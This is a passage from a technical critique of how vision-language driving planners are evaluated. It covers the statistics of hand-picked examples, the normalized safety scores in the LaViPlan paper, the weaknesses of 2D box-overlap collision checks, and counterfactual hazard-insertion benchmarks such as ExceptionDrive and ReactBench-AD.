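These limits assume that the judge notices every failure. If the judge misses half of them, perhaps because they depend on speed, the limits double, to 1.2 percent for 500 cases and 79 percent for six. The limits also assume that the cases are independent, which several frames from one drive are not. CODA's images were heavily filtered, so a low failure rate on CODA-LM would apply to similar images, not to all the hazards that drivers meet.

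Six good examples picked for display don't show that a planner rarely fails, because a planner that fails on 494 of the 500 test images would still have six successes to pick.

Deciding which of two models is better can take far fewer cases. If LaViPlan were equally good before and after reinforcement learning, and ties were impossible, the later model would win all six of six randomly drawn pairs only 1.6 percent of the time (1 in 64). Six random pairs, judged without knowing which model drew which line, could therefore have given Oh fair evidence of which model is better, though very little about how safe either one is. When the author picks the pairs, six wins don't show which model is better, because two equally good models would each win about 250 of the 500 test images, leaving plenty to choose from.

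### What inspection is good for

Looking at drawn paths is still worthwhile because people notice mistakes that nobody thought to measure. A program that checks for overlaps with labeled obstacles won't flag a path that crosses an unlabeled pothole, runs into a ditch or starts beside the car, but a person sees these errors at once. A person may also see why a path is wrong. *WorkDrive* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how vision-language models in work zones rely on familiar things, such as lane markings and permanent signs, even where cones have redefined the lane. Someone looking at a few such paths could recognize the pattern, whereas an average error would show only that the paths were bad.

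Researchers can count a pattern once someone has recognized it. *Work Zones challenge VLM Trajectory Planning* (2025) sorts the results of six vision-language models on ROADWork into eight patterns and measures the errors for each. Turning in a work zone was one of the two hardest. Jiang and colleagues trained their model to avoid a mismatch that a viewer might notice, by rewarding it when the sideways maneuver it named agreed with the trajectory it then produced. This lowered its ADE on ROADWork by 3.0 percent, after better reasoning examples had already lowered it by 9.0 percent. Luo and colleagues, who identified three failure patterns from displayed cases, write that such pictures "complement, rather than replace" metrics.

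Oh's inspection could have been much stronger with little extra work. A program could pick images at random, or use the whole test set, and shuffle the two models' paths so that the judges don't know which is which. Two or three people who didn't build the planner could then judge each path against written criteria. At 20 seconds per path, judging both models' paths on all 500 images would take each person less than six hours. The paper could report how many failures each judge found and show every failure in a supplement.

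Drawing each path as a band as wide as the car would reveal the collision with the cone in the example above. For planners that output trajectories, a drawing can also show braking. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) compares two training stages of a planner on 291 scenes with unfamiliar objects added, and it plots the plans for all 291 instead of selecting a few. Each line traces the front bumper over four seconds, so a car that brakes leaves a shorter line. LaViPlan's paths can't be drawn this way because they don't include times.

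## Counting overlaps with labeled obstacles in the image

To get a failure rate by eye, someone has to look at every picture with a drawn path. CODA-LM's images come with labeled boxes around obstacles, so a program can instead check thousands of paths for overlaps with those boxes. Oh added such a check to the LaViPlan paper and combined its results into a safety score. LaViPlan appears to do best on this score, but working backward from the published scores leads to a different conclusion.

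### Three measures and one score

The program joins the model's 20 points into a line and compares this line with every labeled box in the image. For each image, it records three things:

1. whether the line touches any box,
2. how many boxes it touches,
3. how many pixels of the line lie inside boxes, added up over all the boxes.

Oh averages each of these over all $N$ images to get the fail rate $F$, the collision count $C$ and the penetration length $P$:

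$$F=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[c_i>0]\qquad C=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}c_i\qquad P=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j}\mathrm{length}(T_i\cap b_{ij})$$

Here $T_i$ is the line in image $i$, $b_{ij}$ is the $j$-th box in that image, and $c_i$ is the number of boxes the line touches. A line that runs 10 pixels through one cone's box and 15 pixels through another's adds one failure, two collisions and 25 pixels. Where two boxes overlap, the stretch of line inside both counts twice, so a row of cones can add more to a model's totals than one large truck does.

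The three measures have different units, so Oh rescales them by min-max normalization. For the fail rate, with 1 as the best result, this amounts to

$$f=\frac{F_{\max}-F}{F_{\max}-F_{\min}}$$

where $F_{\min}$ and $F_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest fail rates among the models compared. The best model gets 1 and the worst gets 0, however far apart they are. Fail rates of 10 and 11 percent become 1 and 0, and so do rates of 10 and 90 percent. With $c$ and $p$ as the rescaled collision count and penetration length, the safety score is a weighted sum:

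$$S=w_f f+w_c c+w_p p$$

Oh uses four sets of weights. The performance-focused set weights the fail rate at 0.5, collisions at 0.3 and penetration at 0.2, and the equal set weights each at about a third. The fail rate has a weight of 0.4 in the balanced set and 0.3 in the safety-focused set, where most of the remainder goes to penetration. The table compares Qwen2-VL without fine-tuning (the baseline), the same model after supervised training on all the ROADWork examples, and LaViPlan.

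| Weighting | Weight on the fail rate | Baseline | Supervised | LaViPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | *0.40* | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Safety-focused | *0.30* | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Performance-focused | *0.50* | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Equal | *0.33* | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

LaViPlan only ties with the supervised model under the performance-focused weights, but Oh concludes that it scores highest under every weighting, "indicating superior safety performance in both driving success and physical impact mitigation". Oh also concludes that the baseline's low scores confirm its limited ability to handle unfamiliar scenes safely.

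### The baseline touched boxes in the fewest images

The baseline's four scores equal the four weights on the fail rate, which is what the formula gives if $f=1$ and $c=p=0$. Even allowing for rounding, the performance-focused and equal scores together require $f$ to be at least 0.95 and $c+p$ to be at most 0.07. So by the published formula, the baseline did best on the fail rate and worst on the other two measures.

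Oh's tables list only combined scores, but the performance-focused and equal ones also limit what the trained models can have achieved. This calculation is not in the LaViPlan paper. The equal score is close to a plain average, so for the supervised model

$$0.5f+0.3c+0.2p=0.56\qquad\text{and}\qquad f+c+p\approx 3\times 0.63=1.89$$

Subtracting 0.2 times the second equation from the first leaves

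$$0.3f+0.1c\approx 0.182$$

Since $c$ can't exceed 1, $f$ must be at least 0.27. For LaViPlan the sum is about 2.10, and the same subtraction leaves

$$0.3f+0.1c\approx 0.14$$

Because $p$ can't exceed 1, $c$ must be at least $1.10-f$. Putting this into the equation gives $0.2f\le 0.03$, so $f$ is at most 0.15.

Even with the largest possible rounding errors in every published score, the supervised model has at least 0.25 and LaViPlan at most 0.21. Using all four scores narrows the supervised model's range to between 0.26 and 0.33. LaViPlan therefore touched boxes in more images than the supervised model, and both did so in far more images than the baseline, relative to the spread among the models. The two trained models are close on the collision count. LaViPlan clearly leads only on penetration length, with nearly 1 compared with about 0.6 for the supervised model.

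$C$ and $P$ are averages over all images, so a few very bad lines can dominate them. This is how a model can fail in the fewest images and still touch the most boxes. On ROADWork, the baseline's last point was off by more than 100 percent of the image size, so many of its lines probably ended outside the picture. Such a line may miss every box, or it may cut across the whole street and touch a dozen, and we can learn little about driving from either result.

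Another possible explanation is that the code behind the table rewarded a high fail rate by mistake. A baseline that was worst on all three measures would then get exactly the same four scores. In that case, LaViPlan would have touched boxes in fewer images than the supervised model, as Oh concludes, but the published safety scores would be wrong. The raw values of $F$, $C$ and $P$ would settle which explanation is correct.

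### Two different models called LaViPlan

Oh trained several versions of LaViPlan with different ratios of easy to hard examples for reinforcement learning. In the ablation tables comparing them, the version with the lowest errors on ROADWork is not the one with the best safety scores on CODA-LM.

| Model | ADE on ROADWork, easy set (%) | Balanced | Safety-focused | Performance-focused | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
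| Supervised, all examples | 4.52 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| LaViPlan, 9:1 | 3.84 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| LaViPlan, 7:3 | 5.55 | **0.64** | **0.73** | **0.56** | **0.70** |
| LaViPlan, 6:4 | **3.62** | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.51 |

The headline result on ROADWork comes from the 6:4 model, while the one on CODA-LM comes from the 7:3 model. On CODA-LM, the 6:4 model scores below the supervised model in all four columns, and below even the baseline's 0.50 in the performance-focused column. On ROADWork, the 7:3 model has a higher average error than the supervised model. No model in these tables has a lower average error than the supervised model and also matches or beats it in all four safety columns. For example, the 9:1 model has a lower average error and scores higher in the safety-focused column, but it scores lower in the balanced and performance-focused columns.

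Oh's explanation for the split, that the safest path isn't always the recorded one, is reasonable. The account of the ratios is less convincing. Oh says 7:3 has more hard examples than 6:4 when discussing ROADWork, but says the opposite when discussing CODA-LM. If the ratio is easy to hard, as the table captions indicate, the CODA-LM description is right and the explanation for the ROADWork results fails.

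The comparison with supervised training is also uneven, because LaViPlan started from a model trained on 4,344 examples, while the supervised model in the safety table was trained on all 5,430. The starting model had the lower average error on the easy set, 4.12 percent against 4.52. Oh gives no safety score for the starting model, so readers can't tell whether reinforcement learning raised or lowered the score on CODA-LM.

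Choosing the mix by its CODA-LM score also tends to make the chosen mix look better than it is, because each measured score is partly luck and the highest is likely to have benefited from it. Suppose a tester tries three mixes on 500 images, and each mix would fail on half of all such images. If their errors are independent, the measured fail rates will vary with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, and the best of the three will look about 1.9 points better than it is, on average. Whether this matters here depends on the raw fail rates, because a normalized gap of 0.1 could represent half a percentage point or ten.

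Selection also weakens the claim that the test is out-of-distribution. LaViPlan never trained on CODA-LM, but if its training mix was chosen because it worked well there, the test set has influenced the model. Oh describes no separate set for choosing the mix. CODA-LM has 4,384 validation images and 500 test images, so Oh could have chosen the mix using the validation images and reported a single result on the test images.

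Other driving papers follow this practice. *ReactDrive* (2026), which tests whether generated video improves a planner's training, kept the test split out of data augmentation, model selection and the choice of final checkpoint (a saved stage of training). *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) fixed the number of training rounds in advance, did not use the evaluation split to select anything, and ran the evaluation once.

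### Scores that change when another model joins

Min-max normalization makes every model's score depend on which other models are in the comparison. The safety table must leave out at least one of the models compared. If Oh had normalized over only the three models shown, the one with the worst fail rate would have $f=0$. That can't be the baseline. It can't be a trained model either, because a model with $f=0$ scores at most $0.3+0.2=0.50$ in the performance-focused column, and both trained models have 0.56. The 6:4 version could be the missing model, because its four scores solve to an $f$ of about zero.

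Among the three models shown, LaViPlan has the worst fail rate, so normalizing over those three would reduce its $f$ to zero and its performance-focused score to 0.50 or less. The baseline, which has no driving training, would stay at exactly 0.50. LaViPlan therefore leads the baseline on the score meant to measure driving success only because the normalization includes another version of LaViPlan, not shown, that did worse.

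Decision theorists call this rank reversal. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026), which applies the idea to AI leaderboards, credits Belton and Gear with first demonstrating it in 1983. According to the paper, adding a model can reverse the order of the others when the number of effectively independent criteria is smaller than the number of models minus one. Oh's comparison meets this condition because it has at least five models and only three criteria, which partly measure the same thing.

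*TOPSIS-RAD* (2026), a paper on methods for ranking options by several criteria, gives an example in which adding an option changes the order of the others even though the new option is worse than all of them. When the limits for each criterion are fixed, the other options in the example keep the same scores and order. *PEJWAK* (2026) proves a similar result for its own ranking method, in which adding or removing options changes nothing for the rest if the directions, weights and normalization limits are all fixed in advance.

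Fixed limits would be easy to set for the fail rate, which already runs from 0 to 1. Penetration length could be expressed as the share of the path inside boxes, which also runs from 0 to 1 if overlapping boxes count only once. The collision count has no natural maximum, but a tester could choose a cap before seeing any results.

The ranking would still depend on the choice of weights. By the arithmetic above, raising the weight on the fail rate to 0.55 and splitting the rest equally would put the baseline ahead of both trained models. It would be hard to argue that 0.50 is a sensible weight and 0.55 is not. The three measures also overlap heavily, since a line adds to all of them if it touches a box and to none if it doesn't. All four columns of weighted scores come from the same lines and boxes, so they are not four separate tests.

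### Touching a box is not a collision

Even with the raw values published, it would be unclear what a low fail rate means. Take a camera 1.5 m above a flat road, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. A point on the road at distance $Z$ meters appears $1500/Z$ pixels below the horizon. A car 30 m ahead and 1.5 m tall therefore fills a box that reaches from the horizon down to 50 pixels below it. Three planners draw straight lines along the lane:

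| Where the line ends | Pixels below the horizon | Length inside the box | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m ahead | 37.5 | 12.5 pixels | Failure |
| 29 m ahead | 52 | 0 | Pass |
| 5 m ahead | 300 | 0 | Pass |

Suppose both cars are driving at 50 km/h. The planner's car needs 2.9 seconds to reach the 40 m mark, and by then the car in front is 70 m from where the planner's car started, so the failing line describes ordinary driving in traffic. If the car in front is standing still, a driver at that speed can stop within about 16 m by braking at 6 m/s² and would not drive the rest of the line. The third line passes, although it might mean an abrupt stop on an open highway.

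Shorter lines therefore tend to score better on this check. A planner that placed all 20 points just in front of the bumper would touch almost nothing and score almost perfectly under all four weightings. NAVSIM's score includes progress partly for this reason, but Oh's has no similar term.

LaViPlan also learned to draw long lines through other cars. When a driver in ROADWork follows a moving car, the recorded path runs through that car's position in the first image. A model that imitates such drivers well will touch more boxes than one that draws lines at random angles, which may be one reason the trained models had worse fail rates than the baseline.

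A line can cross an object's box even when the planned path misses the object. Suppose the road bends right with a radius of 100 m, and a pedestrian stands 20 m ahead and 4 m to the right of the car's current heading. A car 1.8 m wide that follows the bend passes the pedestrian with about a meter to spare. About 20 m farther on, the path runs behind the pedestrian as seen from the camera, so the drawn line enters the pedestrian's box. The program then records a collision with someone the car has already passed. The box covers a region of the image, including everything visible behind the pedestrian, so a line crossing it doesn't necessarily mean that the car would hit the pedestrian on the ground.

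The opposite error, a missed collision, can occur because the line has no width. People judging drawings by eye can miss collisions for the same reason. Tests with three-dimensional labels avoid this by checking the car's own outline. For its collision rate, *HYPE* (2025) counts trajectories in which the planner's car overlaps another road user's box at any time step. *DriveMamba* (2026) also estimates the car's heading from the trajectory points, because a turning car covers different ground from one going straight.

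The traveler's width can greatly affect results. Zhao, Chen and Yang (2026), in *EgoPathBench*, asked ten vision-language models to plan indoor routes by choosing numbered points in a photograph, and checked the routes against a 3D model of the room. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, reached the goal legally in 41.7 percent of cases when the checking program treated the traveler as a point. With the same views and targets but a robot 0.6 m wide, it succeeded in 10.0 percent. The rules for reaching the goal also differed somewhat between the two tasks, so width may not account for the entire drop. Zhao and colleagues argue that a trace drawn in a 2D image can't be used to verify clearance.

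#### Which boxes, and what has none

It isn't clear from the algorithm which boxes Oh used. CODA's *Data Usage* page lists 80,180 labeled objects for the 9,768 images, about eight per image. The labels cover every pedestrian, cyclist and common vehicle, but only those unusual objects that block or might block the road. CODA-LM's 21,537 annotations for corner cases, about two per image, are a natural choice for a test of rare hazards.

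Counting overlaps with all the boxes produces false collisions with ordinary cars in the lane ahead, like the one in the table, but counting only overlaps with the corner cases can miss real collisions. Chen and colleagues show an example in which the text describes a black SUV directly ahead with its brake lights on, but the corner-case boxes mark only a construction vehicle and a barrier, so a path straight into the back of the SUV could pass.

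Neither set of boxes includes curbs, ditches, walls or the edge of the road, so a planner can improve its safety score by leaving the road to avoid every cone. The same flaw has appeared in tests with much better data. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) describes how the planner UniAD swerved to the road boundary to avoid possible danger from the opposite lane and caused another accident there, which the usual collision rate did not include. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) separately counts how often the car's outline crosses the mapped road boundary. For VAD, a common comparison planner, this happened in 1.92 percent of cases on average. The same count isn't possible on CODA, which has no map.

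The program also compares future positions of the planner's car with present positions of everything else, so it may miss a child about to step off the curb and count an overlap with a cyclist who will soon have left the lane. *ReactDrive* also uses boxes in images, but it runs a detector on later frames of generated video and flags a frame only if a vehicle overlaps the region immediately ahead of the planner's car. A vehicle 30 m away needn't trigger that rule, and the later frames, which CODA-LM lacks, show where that vehicle has gone.

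### What camera calibration would repair

Some of these errors come from working in pixels, and they would shrink if the tester knew the camera's focal length and height. The bottom edge of a box usually marks where the object meets the road. Its distance below the horizon gives the distance to the object, $Z$, and its position left or right of the image center gives the sideways offset:

$$X=\frac{Z\,\Delta u}{f_{\mathrm{cam}}}$$

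Here $\Delta u$ is the number of pixels from the center and $f_{\mathrm{cam}}$ is the focal length in pixels. The same conversion turns the planner's 20 points into positions on the road. The tester can then widen the line to the width of the car and measure clearance in meters. In the example with the bend, the pedestrian would be at 20 m and the point where the line crosses the box would be at about 38 m, so the false collision would disappear.

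*Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) uses a planner's needs to decide which parts of an image to examine more closely. It describes software that works out an object's footprint on the ground using only the camera's height and internal calibration. Tests that insert hazards into real scenes can also define those hazards as regions on the road surface.

Flat ground is a strong assumption, however. In the example above, an object 30 m away touches the road 50 pixels below the horizon. If the horizon shifts by 5 pixels, about 0.3 degrees, as it can when the car's nose dips under braking, the estimate changes to 27 or 33 m, depending on the direction of the shift. At 60 m, the same shift changes it to 50 or 75 m. The method also fails when another car hides the bottom of the object, and it can't measure how far the object extends away from the camera.

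Li and colleagues used lidar to find hazards in ONCE, so the distances to many objects in that part of the collection could be recovered from the original recordings. For other images, a tester could use a model that estimates depth from a single photograph. *Work Zones challenge VLM Trajectory Planning* used one such model, MiDaS, to sort work-zone objects into distance bands, the closest being under 4 m. It still measured path errors in pixels, and counted a path as wrong if its average error exceeded 50 pixels and its final error exceeded 100. With a 1,000-pixel focal length, a sideways error of 50 pixels equals half a meter at a distance of 10 m and 1.5 m at 30 m.

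Calibration can't supply the car's speed, the later positions of other road users or the edge of the road. A tester could check how much these gaps matter by running the program on paths that people drove. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023) describes such a check of an older collision test, which placed objects on a coarse grid. With 0.6 m cells, the test reported collisions in 4.8 percent of the human drives in the training set and 3.0 percent in the validation set, although the cars had hit nothing.

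ROADWork has recorded human paths, and a detector could add obstacle boxes to any images that lack them. If the human paths touched boxes in, say, a third of the images, a planner whose paths did so equally often might be driving no worse than people do, and a planner whose paths never touched a box might be predicting paths too short to be useful.

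## Inserting hazards into real scenes and checking the response

A photograph from CODA shows a road with a hazard but not the same road without it, so it can't be used to tell whether a planner steered because of the hazard. For *ExceptionDrive*, released in September 2026, Luo and colleagues took real scenes from nuScenes, added a hazard to each with an image editor, and ran planners on the original and edited images. All other inputs stay the same, so a difference between a planner's two trajectories should come from the edit.

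nuScenes does include the recorded drives, but adding a hazard makes them useless as a reference. The driver may have gone straight through the place where the road has now collapsed. A planner that reproduced this drive exactly would have an ADE of zero and end up in the hole. Luo and colleagues therefore compare the new trajectory with the position of the hazard instead.

### Making the pairs

Luo and colleagues defined 21 tasks in six families. Each task specifies a hazard, the scenes it suits, where it must appear and which responses are acceptable. About a quarter of the benchmark covers sudden emergence, such as a hidden pedestrian entering the car's path, and about another quarter covers conflicts over passing through a narrow gap. The other families are blocked lanes, road-surface hazards, conflicts at intersections, and conflicts over signals and rules.

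Combining 21 tasks with 850 nuScenes scenes gives 17,850 combinations. A VLM examined the camera views and kept 3,446 combinations, rejecting those where, for example, the hazard would leave the right plan unclear or require large changes to the scene. For each combination it kept, the VLM chose a position for the hazard and wrote an editing instruction for each camera that would show it. The image editor then changed only the part of each picture where the hazard belonged.

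A VLM checked whether each edit was plausible, visible and consistent between cameras, and 3,181 pairs passed. People then inspected 168 of these pairs and accepted 163. Given the sample size, up to about 7 percent of the approved pairs could be faulty, which is far too few to explain the planners' failure rates.

Finally, software based on BEVFormer, a model that estimates positions on the ground from camera images, marked each hazard as a four-sided region on the ground. The region covers the area a physical obstacle occupies or, for a red light or a right-of-way conflict, the area the car must not enter. These regions avoid the false collisions that 2D boxes can produce.

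### Four measures

Let $u_i$ be 1 if the car's footprint, swept along the planned trajectory, touches the hazard region in scene $i$, and 0 if it doesn't. Let $d_i$ be the smallest distance between the swept footprint and the region, and $d_{\mathrm{safe}}$ the required clearance. Unsafe Rate (UR) is the share of scenes in which the plan enters the region, and Hazard Clearance Compliance (HCC) gives credit for keeping a distance:

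$$\mathrm{UR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}u_i\qquad\qquad \mathrm{HCC}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-u_i)\,\min\!\left(\frac{d_i}{d_{\mathrm{safe}}},1\right)$$

Hazard Proximity Response (HPR) is highest when the clearance is exactly the required one:

$$\mathrm{HPR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-u_i)\,\frac{d_{\mathrm{safe}}}{|d_i-d_{\mathrm{safe}}|+d_{\mathrm{safe}}}$$

Counterfactual Trajectory Shift (CTS) is the mean distance between the planner's own two trajectories, with $e_{i,t}$ the position at step $t$ in the edited scene and $o_{i,t}$ the position in the original:

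$$\mathrm{CTS}=\frac{1}{N(T+1)}\sum_{i,t}\lVert e_{i,t}-o_{i,t}\rVert_2$$

The sum runs over all $N$ scenes and all $T+1$ time steps.

Suppose the required clearance is 1 m and three plans come within 0, 0.5 and 3 m of their hazards.

| Actual clearance | Enters region | HCC | HPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 m | No | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 3 m | No | 1 | 0.33 |
| **Average** | **33% (UR)** | **0.50** | **0.33** |

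The plan that passes too close has twice the HPR of the plan that leaves plenty of room. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a high HPR doesn't imply safety. They treat HPR and CTS as diagnostics and compare planners mainly on UR and HCC.

Like Oh's safety score, these measures don't reward progress, so a parked car would usually score perfectly on UR and HCC. They also don't account for when the car reaches the region, so a plan that waits for a pedestrian to cross and then drives over the same spot counts as unsafe.

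### Seven planners

The last column of this table, which isn't in the ExceptionDrive paper, divides HCC by the share of plans that stayed out of the region. This separates plans that hit the hazard from plans that pass too close.

| Planner | UR (%) | HCC (%) | CTS (m) | Average HCC of plans that stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | **78.11** | **21.03** | 1.57 | 0.96 |
| Impromptu VLA | 78.92 | 19.64 | **2.20** | 0.93 |
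| LightEMMA | 79.51 | 18.66 | 1.68 | 0.91 |
| VAD | 80.26 | 13.89 | 1.68 | 0.70 |
| AutoVLA | 81.93 | 10.37 | 1.97 | 0.57 |
| OmniDrive | 83.36 | 9.52 | 1.40 | 0.57 |
| DrivoR | 92.13 | 4.86 | 1.25 | 0.62 |

Every planner entered the hazard region in more than three quarters of the scenes. ST-P3, the oldest of the seven (2022), did best, and DrivoR (2026) did worst. When ST-P3 stayed out of the region, it usually kept the full clearance, so nearly all of its failures came from entering the region. AutoVLA and OmniDrive often passed too close even when they avoided the hazard.

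The order of the top three is uncertain. Sampling error alone is about ±1.4 percentage points for each unsafe rate, and the uncertainty is larger because several pairs can come from the same scene.

Impromptu VLA changed its trajectory the most but was not the safest. For all seven planners, most of the change was along the direction of travel, which suggests they changed speed. But CTS has no sign, so a planner that sped up toward a hazard could score the same as one that braked.

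### Would the original plans have hit the hazard too?

Interpreting an unsafe rate of 80 percent requires knowing how many of the planner's original trajectories would have crossed the same regions. If 95 percent would have, the planner avoided some hazards because they were there, but if 80 percent would have, the hazards made no difference to its overall safety. The main ExceptionDrive paper doesn't report this rate, although Luo and colleagues could calculate it without running any planner again, because they already use the original trajectories for CTS.

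Without that comparison, ST-P3's lead may have nothing to do with hazards. Its plans may be shorter, or may more often leave the lane where the VLM put the obstacle. Impromptu VLA's scores add to this doubt. Its HCC stays between 17.9 and 20.3 percent in all six families, although stopping for a signal and steering around a hole are different skills. A planner that mostly avoided hazards by luck could produce such even scores.

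*ReactBench-AD* (November 2026) makes the missing comparison. It inserts a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car into 3,228 scenes from NAVSIM and 1,045 from Nvidia's PhysicalAI-AV dataset. The object goes where the recorded car's front bumper would be 0.5 to 2 seconds later, so a plan that follows the recorded drive will hit it. The test then scores both the planner's original plan and its new one against the object.

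Alpamayo 2, an Nvidia planner that writes out its reasoning before planning, avoided a pedestrian standing two seconds ahead in 52.0 percent of the NAVSIM scenes. Its original plans would have avoided the same pedestrian in 43.4 percent, so only the difference of 8.6 percentage points is a response to the pedestrian.

For four of the six planners, seeing a pedestrian hardly helped, raising the share of safe plans by at most 2.1 points. The best result came from Alpamayo 1.5 on PhysicalAI-AV, which resembles its training data. With a standing pedestrian two seconds ahead, its share of safe plans rose from 2.3 to 38.0 percent, but most plans were still unsafe.

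### Unchanged motion history

Luo and colleagues kept each planner's historical information and navigation command unchanged. The comparison requires this, but the recorded motion still comes from a driver who had no reason to slow down, so a planner that relies heavily on its own past motion will tend to keep going.

Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, tested the Alpamayo 1.5 planner on pairs of simulated scenes with the same motion history, one with a stationary obstacle and one without. With the obstacle present, 58.1 percent of the plans entered its footprint. Yet a simple classifier could detect the obstacle almost perfectly from the planner's internal image features, so the information had reached the planner but had too little effect on its speed.

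In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) measured how much each input affects a small planner's internal features. The image directly explained 14.3 percent of the variation in these features, and its interactions with motion and route explained another 18.5 percent. These shares depend on which motions and routes the researchers combined with the images, but they suggest that editing part of an image may have limited influence on the features.

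Leaving the history unchanged is fair only for some hazards. A driver would not have slowed down yet when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, but would probably have been braking already when approaching a collapsed road. A steady speed close to the hole is therefore an unusual combination that may not appear in a planner's training data.

If Luo and colleagues also left past camera frames unedited, a planner that reads several frames would receive a hazard that appears suddenly in the last one. *ReactBench-AD* draws its objects into every frame the planner receives, correctly positioned for each moment. The plans from AutoVLA, which reads four frames per camera, still changed little. With a crossing pedestrian, 34.9 percent of its pairs of plans differed by less than 5 cm on average.

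### Do the edits look real to a planner?

People found the edits acceptable, with a 97 percent approval rate in the audit, but a planner could still fail to recognize an oddly drawn object or react to a blurred patch that people overlook. A good control would be a harmless edit, such as the same object placed well off the road. The main ExceptionDrive paper reports no such control, so part of the CTS may come from the planner reacting to the editing rather than to the hazard.

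AutoVLA's CTS of 1.97 m is suspiciously large. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) reports that blanking all of AutoVLA's cameras on nuScenes scenes moved its plans by 2.37 m on average. One local edit therefore seems to have moved the plan nearly as far as removing every image. The two figures may cover different lengths of time, but something besides the hazard may have contributed to the 1.97 m shift.

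Randomness is one possible cause, because some planners give a different trajectory each time they run. In *ReactBench-AD*, changing only the random starting noise moved Alpamayo 1.5's plans by 0.68 m. To exclude this effect, the benchmark uses the same random seed for both plans in a pair. Luo and colleagues say they used identical settings but don't mention seeds in the main paper.

Other researchers have tested the realism of their edits in several ways:

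- **Human ratings.** Manalu and colleagues removed objects instead of adding them. Five people rated the output of three removal tools on a five-point scale, and the best averaged 4.61. The researchers also discarded pairs with telltale traces, such as the red glow of a taillight whose car was gone.
- **Object detectors.** A detector found 99.3 percent of the objects inserted for *ReactBench-AD*, so they were at least recognizable.
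- **Patches on empty road.** Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, erased pedestrians, then applied the same kind of fill to empty road. The fill alone accounted for 5 to 17 percent of the effect of erasing a pedestrian.
- **Real obstacles.** *ReactBench-AD* also uses 308 unedited images with a real stationary vehicle ahead and changes only the speed and past motion that the planner receives.

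The test with real vehicles is the most convincing because unnatural edits can't explain the failures. It covered ReCogDrive, DriveWAM and SimWAM, three planners that read only the current image. With the vehicle 1.5 seconds ahead, at most 1 percent of their plans were safe, although braking at 3 m/s² would have been enough.

None of those three planners is in ExceptionDrive, but AutoVLA was tested on both benchmarks and by Yang and colleagues. It responded weakly when one team erased pedestrians and when another added objects rendered from 3D models. The two methods leave different traces in the image, so the editing alone probably doesn't explain AutoVLA's poor result in ExceptionDrive.

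### Where the hazard is, and whether the car can stop

In ExceptionDrive, the editor draws the hazard and BEVFormer then estimates where it is on the road. Luo and colleagues checked each region against the camera views and calibration, but the main paper doesn't give the remaining error in meters. If a plan actually passes 0.6 m from a hazard and the required clearance is 1 m, its HCC should be 0.6. Estimating the region 0.6 m too close to the planned path would lower the HCC to 0, and estimating it 0.4 m too far away would raise it to 1.

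Random errors would turn some hits into misses and some misses into hits, so they would affect the ranking more than the conclusion that planners often fail. *ReactBench-AD* avoids the problem by choosing the hazard's position on the road before drawing it rather than after. It uses lidar to find the road surface, then draws a 3D model at the chosen position.

The main ExceptionDrive paper also gives no planning horizon, speeds or distances to the hazards, so a reader can't tell how many intrusions a planner could have prevented. At 36 km/h, a car braking hard at 8 m/s² needs about 6 m to stop, so no plan can avoid a hazard 5 m away if there is no room to steer around it.

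Results from similar tests suggest that most failures are avoidable. In *ReactBench-AD*, braking at 8 m/s² could always prevent the collision unless the object was only half a second ahead, and even then it would have been enough in roughly three quarters of the scenes. Cercola and colleagues gave Alpamayo 1.5's trajectory generator the obstacle's exact position and guided it toward stopping in time. Intrusions fell from 58.1 to 14.5 percent, and all the rest involved obstacles 8 m away, the closest distance tested.

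A short horizon, by contrast, makes a planner look safer. When Cercola and colleagues repeatedly fed the same frame to VaVAM, a video-based planner, its plans became too short to reach the obstacle, so its intrusion rate dropped to zero.

### Can a planner pass such a test?

*ReactBench-AD* trained ReCogDrive to brake, which is evidence that the test itself is not at fault even if every planner fails. The training data combined edited scenes that require braking, edited scenes with the same objects off the car's path, and ordinary scenes. The scenes with off-path objects kept the model from learning to brake whenever an image looked edited.

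After 276 training steps, seeing the object increased the share of safe plans by 41.4 points, compared with 0.5 points before those steps. For animals, which were not in the training data, the increase went from 0.1 to 28.1 points. With real stationary vehicles, the share of safe plans rose from 6.8 to 54.2 percent. The model's PDMS on ordinary driving barely changed, from 86.2 to 86.0 out of 100. A planner can therefore do much better on this kind of test by learning a response that also works in unedited images.

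ReCogDrive's original training had the opposite effect. Over successive stages, its PDMS rose from 84.1 to 86.5 and then 90.8, while the gain from seeing a stationary car two seconds ahead, at speeds below 20 km/h, fell from 10.4 to 4.9 and then 3.3 points. This may be one reason newer planners don't beat ST-P3 on ExceptionDrive, though nobody has tested that explanation.

### Avoiding the hazard is not the whole task

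Luo and colleagues write that they measure "local hazard compliance rather than complete route validity or closed-loop safety". A plan that avoids a hole by swerving into oncoming traffic therefore gets the maximum HCC score.

In the NAVSIM scenes, 52.0 percent of Alpamayo 2's plans avoided the standing pedestrian, but only 23.5 percent of all its plans also avoided every other road user and stayed on the road. More than half of the plans that avoided the pedestrian were therefore unsafe in another way. ExceptionDrive would still count those unsafe plans as successes if they kept the required clearance. The proportion of unsafe plans may be lower for other planners, because Alpamayo 2 was using unfamiliar camera inputs.

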